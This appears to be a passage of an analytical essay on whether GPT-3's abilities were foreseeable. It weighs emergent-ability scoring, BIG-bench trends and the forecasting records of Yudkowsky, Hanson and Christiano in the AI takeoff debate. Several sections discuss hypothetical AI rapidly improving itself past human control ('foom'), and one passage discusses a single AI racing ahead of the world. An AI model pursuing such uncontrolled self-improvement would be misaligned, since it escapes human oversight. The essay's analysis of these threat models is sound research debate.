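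However, AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of earlier progress, which works badly here. If the best score on a task has been rising by a tenth of a point a year, a gain of 80 points counts as 800 years of progress. If the score has not risen at all, the gain counts as infinitely many years. Almost any ability that starts near zero would then be a larger discontinuity than the invention of nuclear weapons, or close to it, which is absurd for three-digit arithmetic.

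Harris worried that if developers scale up in large steps, one generation might be harmless and the next surprisingly far up the curve for a dangerous ability, with no warning in between. This could happen without any discontinuity in the technology. The risk depends on how far apart developers space their models and whether they test the smaller ones for that ability.

### Was arithmetic typical?

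Arithmetic might have been an oddity. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, by Lukas Finnveden, offered the best evidence on this at the time. He took the published scores of all eight of OpenAI's models and put them on a common scale, where 0 means guessing and 100% means a perfect score:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a test with four choices, for example, guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60% on a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. Finnveden then compared these scores with each model's prediction error. Most benchmarks improved smoothly and at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic and a set of word-scrambling puzzles stayed flat across the small models and then rose very fast.

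He counted this as some evidence that particular tasks can improve suddenly, but he mostly attributed it to how narrow these tasks are, since a model that learns the method can apply it every time. He made the fits after GPT-3 came out, so they can't show who foresaw its abilities. They did allow the approach to be tested on later models, and he went on to compare his curves with Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 and with GPT-4.

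Smooth progress on most benchmarks may also explain the early disappointment with GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern remembers readers scoffing at a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 that had gained only moderately on standard tests. The average scores looked ordinary, but the model surprised people on particular tasks and in what they found when they used it.

In late 2021 a second body of evidence was arriving from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 text tasks that researchers from many institutions had contributed. The tasks ranged from answering scientific questions to measuring self-awareness. BIG-bench's organisers had shown early results at a workshop, and a commenter called RomanS summarised them in the thread. As models grew from 10 million to 10 billion parameters, the overall score rose roughly with the logarithm of size. Beyond 10 billion it rose much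 faster, roughly in proportion to size. On some tasks the score went from about zero to almost human level.

If scores grow logarithmically with model size, every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points, whereas if they grow proportionally, it multiplies the score by ten. Proportional growth can't last long on a test with a maximum score, since a model at 10% would reach 100% after one more tenfold increase. The steep part could therefore only have been the middle of an S-curve or a temporary effect of which tasks were in the collection.

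Another commenter raised the second possibility. The most exciting tasks to submit are ones that small models fail and large models are starting to solve, and a collection full of these would show late acceleration even if nothing unusual happened to the models. For example, if models go from failing to passing twelve tasks at different sizes, three in each tenfold range from 100 million to a trillion parameters, the average score rises by a steady 25 points per range. If the six easiest tasks are removed, the same models average zero until 10 billion parameters and then gain 50 points per range.

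RomanS agreed that this was a good point. He said the organisers had accepted almost every submission, and contributors had tended to submit the hardest text tasks they could imagine, including humour, ethics, chess and mazes. He added that the early results covered only about 90 of the 206 tasks and that the scoring had changed since. The person who raised the objection admitted that he might not have predicted the acceleration, and that it fitted many people's impressions of GPT-3. He pointed out that Finnveden's graphs showed no real acceleration except in arithmetic. OpenAI had selected those benchmarks for its own paper, but its selection was less likely to favour tasks that only large models could do.

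The difficulty persisted in later data. In *First principles on AI scaling*, Dynomight plotted BIG-bench scores against prediction error for a small set of models trained on the same data. Accuracy seemed to rise sharply once the error fell far enough, but the line was fitted to only three models, and Dynomight called it highly uncertain. Comparing more models was hard because developers often tested them on different BIG-bench tasks or didn't use BIG-bench at all.

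### Lines in the wrong variables

Vaniver agreed that the trend lines were straight but called them "straight lines in the wrong variables". Barnett had replied to Vaniver's revenue example that every product goes from no revenue to some, and that this matters to the takeoff debate only if going from zero to one is very important in itself. For most products it isn't, because the first sales are small.

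Computer security is a harder case for Vaniver. He expected that by about 2050 some model would be able to do significant security analysis of the code in use in 2020, but he could not say when in those thirty years it would happen. He thought that in retrospect the change would look like somebody flicking a switch, even though models would have improved steadily on toy problems beforehand. Unlike a first sale, which earns only a little money, the first model that can find serious flaws in widely used software could do a lot of damage immediately.

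Vaniver made the same argument about history. A graph of the economic value of horses would be smooth most of the time, with new trends starting when people first domesticated horses, invented stirrups, took horses to America, and began using cars. To understand why the graph looks as it does, it is most useful to study the few points where a trend starts or stops, which is where extrapolation helps least. This is a good point about explanation but a weaker criticism of gradualism, because Barnett was claiming only that extrapolation beats the available alternatives, and Vaniver did not offer a way to predict when new trends would start.

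Barnett asked for a testable prediction. He said that if visible abilities jump while prediction error changes smoothly, it should be possible to pick a measurable ability, predict a discontinuity and bet on it. He would be surprised to find many concrete measures, such as accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to, that changed abruptly as perplexity improved, though he allowed that arithmetic might be one. He gave no number, so it is hard to say how many exceptions would have proved him wrong.

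A commenter called ESRogs gave gradualists a further reason not to be alarmed by jumps in single tasks. Doing things in the real world takes many abilities, so when a model suddenly masters one, another becomes the bottleneck. Unless many abilities jump together, the overall effect is smoother than progress in any one of them. This argument is persuasive for economic output, where a job may consist of dozens of tasks, but less reassuring about security, because an attacker may lack only one ability, and a jump in that one is then enough.

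### Emergent abilities and how researchers scored them

In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, gave a name to what Gwern had described. It collected abilities that were essentially absent in small models and appeared sharply in larger ones. The post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) explains that, when plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale, performance typically stays no better than trivial for a while and then rises sharply. The post also says that Wei and colleagues showed such cases to be common, well beyond the arithmetic and word puzzles known from GPT-3.

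The main challenge came a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer and colleagues. According to *Scaling laws*, a set of online study notes, the paper argued that some of the jumps are artefacts of nonlinear scoring. An all-or-nothing test gives no credit for a nearly right answer, which alone can make steady improvement look like a sudden rise.

The arithmetic is simple. If a task takes k steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

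probability that the whole answer is right = p^k

| Accuracy on each step | All 3 steps right | All 10 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises only from about 0.1% to 11%. Another 19 points of accuracy per step, to 99%, raises that success rate to 90%. One AI safety researcher reported a similar pattern in his own experiments with language models. Larger models were dramatically better at maths problems that took several steps, while their accuracy at a single step rose more evenly. He thought that whether this counted as a new ability depended on the definition, but that in practice the competence was discontinuous.

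The scoring argument means that nothing strange has to happen inside the model at a particular size. It also lets forecasters measure p on small models, extrapolate it, and raise it to the power k. But usefulness still jumps, and the sharp curve is the one that matters for tasks where a partly correct result is no use. An accountant can't use a total with two wrong digits, and a ten-step attack on a computer fails if the ninth step fails.

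According to the same notes, the argument does not cover several abilities, including following instructions and working through a problem step by step before answering. The notes give no evidence for this, so it deserves only modest weight. To use the method, a forecaster must also know in advance which task to measure and how it breaks into steps. In 2018 nobody was measuring how well small language models handled the individual digits of a sum.

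Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* later tested such forecasts directly by fitting benchmark scores to scaling laws, predicting the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones, and comparing the predictions with the actual scores. Scores averaged over many tasks were moderately predictable. Scores on single tasks were less so, though the method still beat chance and a simple baseline that used each task's average.

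This result shows that Barnett was right that a competent observer could forecast a model's overall level from trends, and that Gwern was right that such a forecast reveals much less about any particular ability. It also narrows their disagreement, because calling particular abilities "less predictable" is a much weaker claim than Gwern's, that a forecaster can answer only questions about the trend line itself. But a back-test uses tasks that already exist, so it can't show whether anyone would have thought of the right tasks beforehand. The difficulty of doing so was a large part of what made GPT-3 surprising.

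The coarse forecasts turned out to be valuable. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, the AI researcher Sam Bowman wrote that scaling laws let researchers precisely predict "some coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable future models will be. A research team can therefore propose a training run costing many millions of dollars and be reasonably confident that the product will be worth something. Harris had inferred from the lack of valuable predictions that gradualists couldn't make them, but by Bowman's account, developers could make a valuable prediction without knowing which abilities the model would have.

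### Two jumps in 2022 and a hundred by 2030

One commenter in the 2021 thread expected many examples in which making a model 100 times larger produced a nonlinear gain in ability. His median guess was at least 2 such examples in 2022 and at least 100 by 2030.

The first half of the prediction can now be judged, and on an ordinary reading it was right. The catalogue by Wei and colleagues appeared that year, and it included multi-step arithmetic, following instructions and step-by-step reasoning. Arithmetic was already familiar from GPT-3, but the other two would be enough if they count as separate examples. On a strict reading the result is less certain, because the commenter didn't say how sharp a gain had to be, whether an example had to be newly discovered, or whether it still counted if giving partial credit made the curve smooth.

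A median guess of "at least 2" means a probability of about 50%. If the forecast came true, its log score is log₂(0.5) = −1. A forecast of 90% would have scored −0.15, which is 0.85 bits better, and one of 10% would have scored −3.32, which is 2.32 bits worse. Nobody else in the thread gave a probability for the same event, so there is no other score to compare it with.

The forecast of 100 examples by 2030 has more than three years left, and it will be hard to settle unless someone first decides what counts as one example. BIG-bench alone has about 200 tasks, so if each task counts, a single family of models could bring the total near 100. The total would be very hard to reach if only broad abilities counted, such as following instructions.

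Even a clear success would be weak evidence about which view of takeoff is right, because the commenter wasn't sure which view his forecast fit. He guessed that it was closer to Christiano's. He pictured jumps in ability becoming commonplace, and takeoff as one unusually large jump that sets off others, perhaps when a model learns how to learn on its own. He gave maybe a 33% chance that everything else would follow within a few days of the right jump. He would have expected two or more ordinary jumps in 2022 whether or not takeoff would be that fast.

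## Yudkowsky's record and his 2008 debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky was more certain than that commenter about which side GPT-3 helped. He brought the model up repeatedly when he went through Christiano's essay in September 2021. In 2008, twelve years before GPT-3 appeared, Robin Hanson had argued against him that a single AI was unlikely to race ahead of the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky now counted GPT-3 among the things that had proved Hanson wrong. That claim can be checked against what the two men wrote in 2008 and what Yudkowsky had written since.

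### What Yudkowsky used GPT-3 to show

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person who finds Christiano's essay convincing is the sort who believed Hanson in 2008 and "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. A few lines later, he listed ideas of Hanson's that he considered refuted, including that AI would remain specialised by field and that nothing as general as GPT-3 would exist.

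He also used GPT-3 to make points that had little to do with Hanson. He remarked that many abilities had seemed to click at once after GPT-2, and allowed that people might look back on GPT-3 as a precursor of something far stronger. He said it wasn't transforming society because it had not crossed the threshold for doing so. He called its generality "weirdly shallow" because it could solve a wider variety of text problems than a chimpanzee but was less smart and less deeply general. He attributed its breadth to gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, and which can memorise shallow patterns from far more data than any animal ever sees.

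These claims don't contradict each other. A model can gain many abilities at once, owe them to shallow patterns, and still be too weak to change the economy. But the claims support different views of takeoff. One of Yudkowsky's main complaints about Christiano's essay was that it relied on a kind of AI nobody could describe, one that generalises widely enough to have a huge economic effect but not widely enough to improve itself. GPT-3 was not such a system, since it had no huge economic effect in 2021, but it was broad despite being weak, and it showed that AI can become broad well before it becomes deep. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, writing that gradient descent follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, at least in systems made entirely of stacked transformer layers. He still thought that somebody could stumble on the deeper kind of generality before the shallow kind had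 spread through the economy.

Yudkowsky also weakened his charge against Hanson soon after making it. He noted that Hanson had not reacted to GPT-3 with surprise, perhaps because Hanson's ideas were too abstract to rule out anything so concrete. Some of Hanson's readers, however, had probably pictured a world without GPT-3. If so, GPT-3 contradicted those readers' expectations but did not refute Hanson.

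Yudkowsky named no one whose expectations GPT-3 had proved wrong, and Christiano replied that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. AlphaGo, the first item on Yudkowsky's list, is easier to check. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, a conversation from the following week, Shulman says he had bet on AlphaGo to beat the champion Lee Sedol. Shulman agreed with Christiano about discontinuities. He had based his bet partly on the earlier trend in Go programs and on how much more DeepMind was spending.

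A commenter also looked up the forecasts on Metaculus, whose users he thought generally agreed with Christiano. Before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first match against a professional, they gave about a 30% chance that an AI would beat a top player in 2016. That forecast gets a log score of −1.74, a moderate surprise. The commenter warned against reading much into it, because the head of DeepMind had already hinted at a breakthrough. Still, people don't seem to have been caught unprepared in either case.

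Yudkowsky later put Christiano in "a distinct and more clueful class" than the early effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good) who had gone along with Hanson. But he insisted that people should predict results like GPT-2 and GPT-3 in advance, ideally in public, and that saying afterwards that they were no surprise isn't enough. That standard is fair, and it applies to his own record too.

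### Tools, insight and hand-coded knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects both exchanges. "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving itself to far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, after which one machine could quickly make technological advances that would take humans decades. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later post comparing their predictions, quotes his summary of this view.

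According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson also expected upheaval, but thought it would come from people learning to emulate human brains in software. They could then copy minds cheaply, which would quickly transform the labour market and the whole economy.

Hanson's opening chapters in his book with Yudkowsky describe an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. Hanson asked whether investors should believe such a company if it claimed that it would soon outgrow everyone else. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose research group in the 1960s built computer tools partly to build better ones. The group invented a good deal of modern computing, including the mouse, but did not take over the economy.

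The part of the debate most relevant to GPT-3 concerned two projects by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO, a program Lenat wrote in the 1980s, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. But he believed it lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people go quickly to promising ideas instead of searching through all the others. He thought Lenat had then wasted his time on Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand.

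Hanson defended Cyc. Lenat had drawn a different lesson from EURISKO. He thought that architecture, the design of an AI system, was overrated, and that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little. People should therefore write knowledge down for them until they know enough to ask questions, read and learn for themselves. Lenat and a colleague had argued in 1993 that AI researchers could get only so far by adjusting their designs, and that somebody would eventually have to supply the content. Hanson found this plausible, and inferred that if accumulated knowledge matters more than clever design, a small team with a better design is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else.

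Yudkowsky replied only with a list of his earlier posts. Hanson summarised their main points, the first being that researchers had wasted years on messy, improvised systems of logic, while elegant mathematical methods such as Bayes nets, which represent how probabilities depend on each other, worked much better. The posts also argued that a mind that can generate knowledge from general principles is better off than one that has to be told everything. Finally, they argued that human words depend on a lot of hidden machinery, so giving a machine only the words is like giving it levers connected to nothing. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of this.

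Neither man was talking about language models, but GPT-3 still bears on several of these positions.

| Position in 2008 | Bearing of GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Hanson: AI will be able to use Cyc well before it can use ordinary writing | Contradicts it |
| Hanson, following Lenat: machines learn slowly because they know too little | Supports it |
| Hanson, following Lenat: people must first enter the knowledge by hand | Contradicts it |
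| Hanson: brain emulation is the likelier route to a transformed economy | Weak evidence against it |
| Hanson: a group that improves its own tools rarely outgrows everyone else | None |
| Yudkowsky: elegant general methods work better than improvised logic | Supports it |
| Yudkowsky: words are no use to a machine without the machinery behind them | Mixed |
| Yudkowsky: self-improving programs need insight to guide their search | None |
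| Yudkowsky: one AI will improve itself far past humans in weeks or hours | None |

Hanson's statement about ordinary writing is the closest thing to a prediction in the exchange. In the comments under his defence of Cyc, one reader asked whether anyone really imagined an AI that would ignore databases like Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, then to scanned books and the open web. Hanson answered a similar doubt by saying that AI able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AI able to use random human writings, since Cyc is more structured and easier to parse. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia, books and the open web.

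Hanson was right in a very literal sense, because Cyc's own software could already draw conclusions from the database in 2008. But he had offered the point as a reason to expect later AI projects to build on Cyc. He wrote that if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, serious projects should import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. GPT-3 acquired a great deal of knowledge without doing so. Hanson seems to have been right that knowledge was a bottleneck but wrong about where AI projects would get it.

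The evidence on architecture is less clear. GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, so the improvement came mostly from size and data. That fits Lenat's view that architecture is overrated. However, both models depended on the transformer, a network design from 2017, and Yudkowsky suggested in September 2021 that transformers might be the key insight behind text prediction. The Penn Treebank results showed that this design was not enough without the data. Neither man emphasized computing power, which allowed OpenAI to use so much data in so large a network. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought the importance of computing power was the surprising thing, given Yudkowsky's models.

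GPT-3 also complicates Yudkowsky's remark about words. The model could not have translated or added without some sort of internal machinery, which it developed in training, so he was right that a list of words is not enough. But OpenAI trained it only on text. Anyone who took from his posts that a machine would need something besides words to develop that machinery would have been surprised.

GPT-3 did not improve itself, so it is not evidence for or against Yudkowsky's central claim, that one AI will improve itself at great speed, and it could not refute Hanson's central claim either. Yudkowsky's statement that GPT-3 refuted "domain specificity" is therefore reasonable as a comment on how Hanson expected AI to develop, but not as evidence about how fast takeoff will be.

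### Hanson's view of the new systems

Eight months after Yudkowsky's comments, Hanson (2022) returned to the subject in *Foom update*, responding to people who had urged him to change his mind because of recent progress in AI. He writes that recent systems used relatively simple architectures, enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets, and performed very well on an "impressively wide range of tasks". This description closely fits GPT-3, though he does not name GPT-3 or Yudkowsky.

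He thought this mattered little for foom. In the scenario he described, a single weak system that its makers fully control rewrites itself over days or weeks until it is more capable than all humans and all other computers together, and its values change unpredictably in the process. The new systems did almost no self-reflection or self-improvement, and their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system. He also pointed out that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he considered weak evidence against a future with one system vastly ahead. He gave this little weight in either direction because he believed AI more capable than humans was still a long way off.

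In 2008 Hanson found it reasonable to call architecture overrated. *Foom Update* at least changes the emphasis, granting that the new systems suggest architecture substantially influences performance, though not obviously more than it did in most earlier AI. Hanson did not discuss Cyc or his comparison between databases and ordinary writing, the points on which GPT-3 most weakens his case.

His argument about self-improvement is strong, though narrow. A model that plays no part in its own design can't be evidence that self-improvement is explosive, so anyone who cites GPT-3 as evidence for foom has to explain the connection. One answer is that foom needs a general system to start from, and GPT-3 made general systems look easier to build. A reader of Hanson's post proposed another route, a "human-assisted" foom, in which better software, more data and modular kits make it easier and easier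 for people to improve AI. GPT-3 fits that better than it fits the 2008 scenario. But that process would involve the whole field of AI research, which is close to what Christiano expects, and it would give no single project an obvious advantage.

Hanson was less convincing about brain emulation. He did not think recent progress was much evidence of whether emulated brains or advanced AI would come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that emulation looks less likely to come first because machine learning has progressed so much faster than brain uploading. This is more persuasive, since faster progress in one technology should lower the probability that the other comes first, even if both have far to go. GPT-3 is only a small part of the evidence for that faster progress.

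The comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* show how hard it is to declare a winner. One commenter would postpone judgement on most of the questions in the debate, because Hanson thinks the decisive period is far off and Yudkowsky thinks that things will change a great deal when it comes. But the commenter thought the evidence on a few questions had shifted enough to show that one of the two men had clearly been very wrong and the other basically right. In the 2021 thread, Yudkowsky made the broader claim that he had come off better than Hanson when their views were compared with how history went. That is probably true of whether machines would learn from hand-built databases or from raw text, but the subject of the debate was self-improvement, and that question was still unresolved.

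### What Yudkowsky had written by May 2020

Before GPT-3, Yudkowsky made his fullest argument for a fast takeoff in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a 2013 technical report. In September 2021 he complained that Christiano's essay ignored the report's kind of analysis, which uses historical observations to infer how much intelligence a given investment produces.

One of its examples concerns Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It could get through all the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in 20.9 hours. Yudkowsky asked whether such minds would really need another year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. If thinking were the only thing holding up the work, they would need

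1.5 years / 1,000,000 ≈ 47 seconds

In practice they would have to wait for factories and experiments, so it would take much longer. But the argument still has force, because a trend that depends on human researchers need not continue at the same rate when something much faster does the research. However, the argument assumes machines that can already do the research, so it has no bearing on whether a network trained to predict text would learn to translate.

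His argument from human evolution bears more directly on scaling. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he reasoned, so a modest change to an ape brain must have produced a whole range of new abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* connects this with GPT-3. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase produced language, mathematics and spaceships. Similarly, developers might make their models a hundred times larger every few years and usually get modest results, but once get enormous ones.

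Someone who believed this in 2018 should have been less surprised by GPT-3 than someone who thought larger networks would never do anything new. But the argument doesn't predict which increase in size will matter. It would have been equally consistent with a disappointing GPT-3, so GPT-3's success does little to support it.

A more testable item comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He recalls a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that human-level AI was far away. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident could not happen within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, naming between them a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them and a high score on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles that require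 common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs had recently scored between 50 and 60% on these, and one panellist was quite confident that nobody would reach 80 or 90% in two years.

When Yudkowsky published the essay in October 2017, about a year remained before the forecast's deadline. GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, and GPT-3 scored between 88 and 90% in May 2020, so the panellist was right. If "quite confident" meant 90%, the forecast earns a log score of −0.15. But only about a year and a half after the deadline, GPT-3 reached the range the panellist had thought unlikely, so the same forecast with a four-year limit would have been wrong.

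This episode does not count for or against Yudkowsky's record, because he made no forecast of his own. After progress on the puzzles came sooner than expected, he remarked only that the panellist might be getting nervous. The episode does support a more general claim, which he repeated in the 2021 thread, that people can rarely tell more than about two years ahead that something in AI will not happen, unless the case is completely obvious.

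He added that sceptics can nevertheless look reliable for a long time. Suppose an achievement will arrive in year 20, and a sceptic predicts at the start of every year that it won't happen within the next five years. The predictions in years 1 to 15 are right and the next five are wrong, so the sceptic is right 75% of the time but never warns that the achievement is coming.

This is a good reason to distrust confident denials. It does not show that Yudkowsky knew what was coming, and his account of his reaction to GPT-2 suggests that he partly misjudged it. He told Shulman that when GPT-2 came out, he thought universal translators that finally worked might be one way for AI to lift the economy. GPT-2 seemed to show that a neural network could hold enough real understanding to translate well. By September 2021 he thought this had not happened. He said he would not be shocked if the next jump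 in GPT models made it possible, but he gave it no more than a 50% chance.

He was describing in 2021 what he had thought in 2019, so this can't count as a prediction either way. It suggests that he took GPT-2 seriously as a sign of understanding when many people regarded it as a curiosity. But he had looked for the effect in a particular commercial product, whereas people were struck by GPT-3's ability to pick up many tasks from examples in the prompt.

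### "A case of me being wrong"

Yudkowsky was fairly open about having misjudged the years before GPT-3. When Christiano told him that any predictions about 2015 to 2020 that one could draw from his views looked "much more wrong than right", he replied that events had gone to "a much more Eliezerish side than Eliezer" on the scale between himself and Hanson. He called this "a case of me being wrong". He has also said that AI based on deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier in the 2010s than in the picture he had argued for in 2008.

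If there really were one scale, this would be a good kind of error to make against Hanson. Suppose Hanson expected the value 0, Yudkowsky expected 5, and the outcome was 10. Give each of them a bell curve around his expectation, with a standard deviation of 5. The difference between their log scores is then

[(10 − 0)² − (10 − 5)²] / (2 × 5² × ln 2) = 75 / 34.7 ≈ 2.2 bits

The outcome would favour Yudkowsky over Hanson by a factor of about 4.5, even though Yudkowsky's forecast was as far from the outcome as it was from Hanson's forecast. But another forecaster who had expected 10 would beat Yudkowsky by 0.7 bits, or a factor of about 1.65. Beating Hanson is therefore only weak evidence that Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, whom he was debating in 2021.

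Using a single scale from Hanson to Yudkowsky is also a problem, because they disagreed about several questions: whether AI would be general, where its knowledge would come from, how much depended on insight, how quickly it would improve itself, and whether one project could get far ahead. An outcome can lie beyond Yudkowsky's position on one question and closer to Hanson's on another. GPT-3 was more general than Yudkowsky had expected, and its method was simple. But it did not improve itself, and much of its ability came from size, which Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight would not have led people to expect.

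This affects what he could infer from his mistake. He took it as a warning that reality might again be more extreme than he expected. In his reply to Christiano on self-improvement, he first put AI that is mediocre at improving itself about a month before AI that is great at it, then added that the gap might be an hour if he was wrong in the same direction again. But if he was wrong because greater size and more data produced gains he had expected to come from insight, the lesson might be the reverse, since progress that depends on buying more chips and running longer training is easier to foresee than progress that depends on one person's idea. Another commenter on the debate thought the big lesson of the decade was that people might fumble their way to very powerful AI before it did much to improve itself, which would remove part of the reason for expecting a takeoff within hours.

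### Naming milestones afterwards

In the 2021 thread, Yudkowsky explained why he had so few forecasts to show. He wrote that people are interested in milestones, which are often hard to define even after they have happened. "GPT-2 was shocking", he said, and GPT-3 had carried the shock further in the same direction, but this was hard to express to somebody looking at a smooth curve of prediction error. He could say that GPT-3 had started to be useful without retraining, just through prompting, but he argued that such a qualitative statement is no good for betting and is much harder to think of beforehand.

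He has a point, because in 2018 few people would have thought to ask whether a language model could learn a task from examples in its prompt, and nobody can give a probability for a question that has not occurred to them. The defence also fits Yudkowsky's view that important changes come from crossing thresholds whose position is unknown.

If nobody could have named the milestone in advance, then Yudkowsky couldn't have either, so he deserves no credit and the gradualists did no worse than he did. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that they were caught flatfooted. He also called GPT-2 "shocking", which suggests that he had not expected the start of the development he later used against them. Some milestones can be named in advance, though. Elsewhere in the same thread, he gave a probability for an AI solving problems at the level of the mathematics olympiad.

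Christiano said he could accept that his disagreement with Yudkowsky might not produce different predictions until very late. But in that case, he said, Yudkowsky should not claim that his own view had made great predictions or that the opposing view had made bad ones.

A commenter called Jotto999 objected to Yudkowsky's claims of success, arguing that the events were too vague to settle and too open to interpretation. "Log score or it didn't happen", he wrote. He later allowed that Yudkowsky might have done better than Hanson overall, but he thought the comparison was more mixed than Yudkowsky suggested. He pointed to a comment by Christiano that listed apparent mistakes on both sides.

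Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that critics were applying this strict standard selectively, refusing to count Yudkowsky's informal successes while passing along complaints about his informal failures. He also doubted that formal scores deserved so much weight, because even a hundred predictions about AI benchmarks would, in his view, supply perhaps 1 to 10% of the evidence about how well somebody reasons about human-level AI. He added that if someone predicted AI progress extremely well for years, he would change his mind about how predictable the field is.

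Bensinger's complaint about consistency is fair. An argument can be good without a forecasting score, and Yudkowsky's case for taking AI seriously was public long before GPT-3. But his remarks about GPT-3 were claims about whom it had surprised. To support them, he would need an earlier statement that made GPT-3 more likely on his view than on Christiano's. Neither the 2013 report nor the 2017 essay contains one.

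## Christiano's claim that GPT-3 fitted his expectations

Christiano thought GPT-3 counted in his favour. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, he rejected the suggestion that the model had caught people like him off guard, and wrote that it felt "much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's", where a mainline is the course of events a person considers most likely. In the same comment he admitted that it is hard to say whom GPT-3 really surprised unless people state some predictions in advance.

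That admission weakens his own claim too. In November 2021 he was comparing a model from May 2020 with what he remembered expecting. He knew that hindsight could mislead him, and gave this as one reason for making bets. Another was that he couldn't reliably work out what Yudkowsky's view would have implied about an event.

Even if he remembered correctly, the claim would be worth only a modest amount of evidence. Yudkowsky described his own attitude to trends as a shrug, since they might stay on course or break. Suppose that means he gave a 50% chance that language models would keep improving on trend. A forecaster who gave 85% would then gain

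log₂(0.85 / 0.50) ≈ 0.77 bits

on him when they did, and one who had been certain would gain exactly one bit. Yudkowsky never gave a number, so the 50% is a guess, but a view that allows for both outcomes can't lose much when either occurs.

### Trends that were supposed to break

Christiano read GPT-3 as a continuation of scaling trends that pessimists had expected to break. He thought the graphs of both perplexity and performance on individual tasks supported this. He wrote that there are always plenty of people who will confidently announce the end of a trend without much argument.

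Christiano expected GPT-3's own trend to break eventually if developers kept using the same kind of data, for what he called a boring reason. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers could often have chosen a different word. A model learns from its errors during training, and some of those errors come from this unavoidable uncertainty. As the model improves, the avoidable errors shrink and the unavoidable ones make up a larger share of what it learns from, so progress slows. He thought this slowdown would be predictable.

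Christiano didn't name the pessimists, and Yudkowsky was not obviously one of them. Christiano said only that he didn't think GPT-3 fitted Yudkowsky's picture of very powerful AI, and that this was open to debate. In an earlier conversation he had given a clearer test. If adding layers to a network stopped working and a clever idea then produced something extraordinary, he would generally count that as evidence for Yudkowsky. With GPT-3, adding layers and parameters to almost the same design kept working, so GPT-3 favours Christiano by this test. But he proposed the test in September 2021, when he already knew GPT-3's results.

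Barnett defended a weaker claim on Christiano's behalf. He said GPT-3 was not unpredictable, in the sense that Christiano would not have strongly denied in 2018 that it would happen. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that Christiano expected GPT-3. For that, we would need something he said before it appeared.

### What he had said before GPT-3

In his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment", Christiano argued that people might build AI with human-level abilities without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He wanted safety researchers to prepare for this possibility. GPT-3 made it look more likely, but the essay was not about language models and did not predict when or whether larger networks would learn new tasks. If GPT-3 had disappointed, he could reasonably have said that the possibility was still open.

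The passage most relevant to GPT-3 in Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff considers the argument that an AI's understanding of the world might "click", going from very little to nearly everything, because all the facts are connected. Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand the argument and was unsure whether it had any merit. Yudkowsky was replying to this passage when he remarked that many abilities had seemed to click at once in GPT-3. Christiano had taken no position on the argument, so GPT-3 could not prove him right or wrong about it.

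Christiano made a riskier claim in his reply to the chimpanzee argument, where he wrote that progress in the usefulness of AI is much more likely to be linear. If GPT-3 had immediately been worth a fortune when GPT-2 was worth almost nothing, that would have looked like evidence against him. GPT-3 was more useful than GPT-2, but nobody in 2021 claimed that it had transformed the economy. If someone had objected that usefulness had jumped, he could have replied that OpenAI built GPT-2 as a research project and had not tried very hard to make it useful.

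Christiano's essay also discussed universality, by which he meant the ability to learn on one's own and, given enough time, reach any level of capability. He thought developers could already build such an AI if they tried, but that it would be very slow. Universality, in his view, wasn't important for performance. GPT-3's ability to do many kinds of tasks does not test these claims, because the model could not keep improving on its own.

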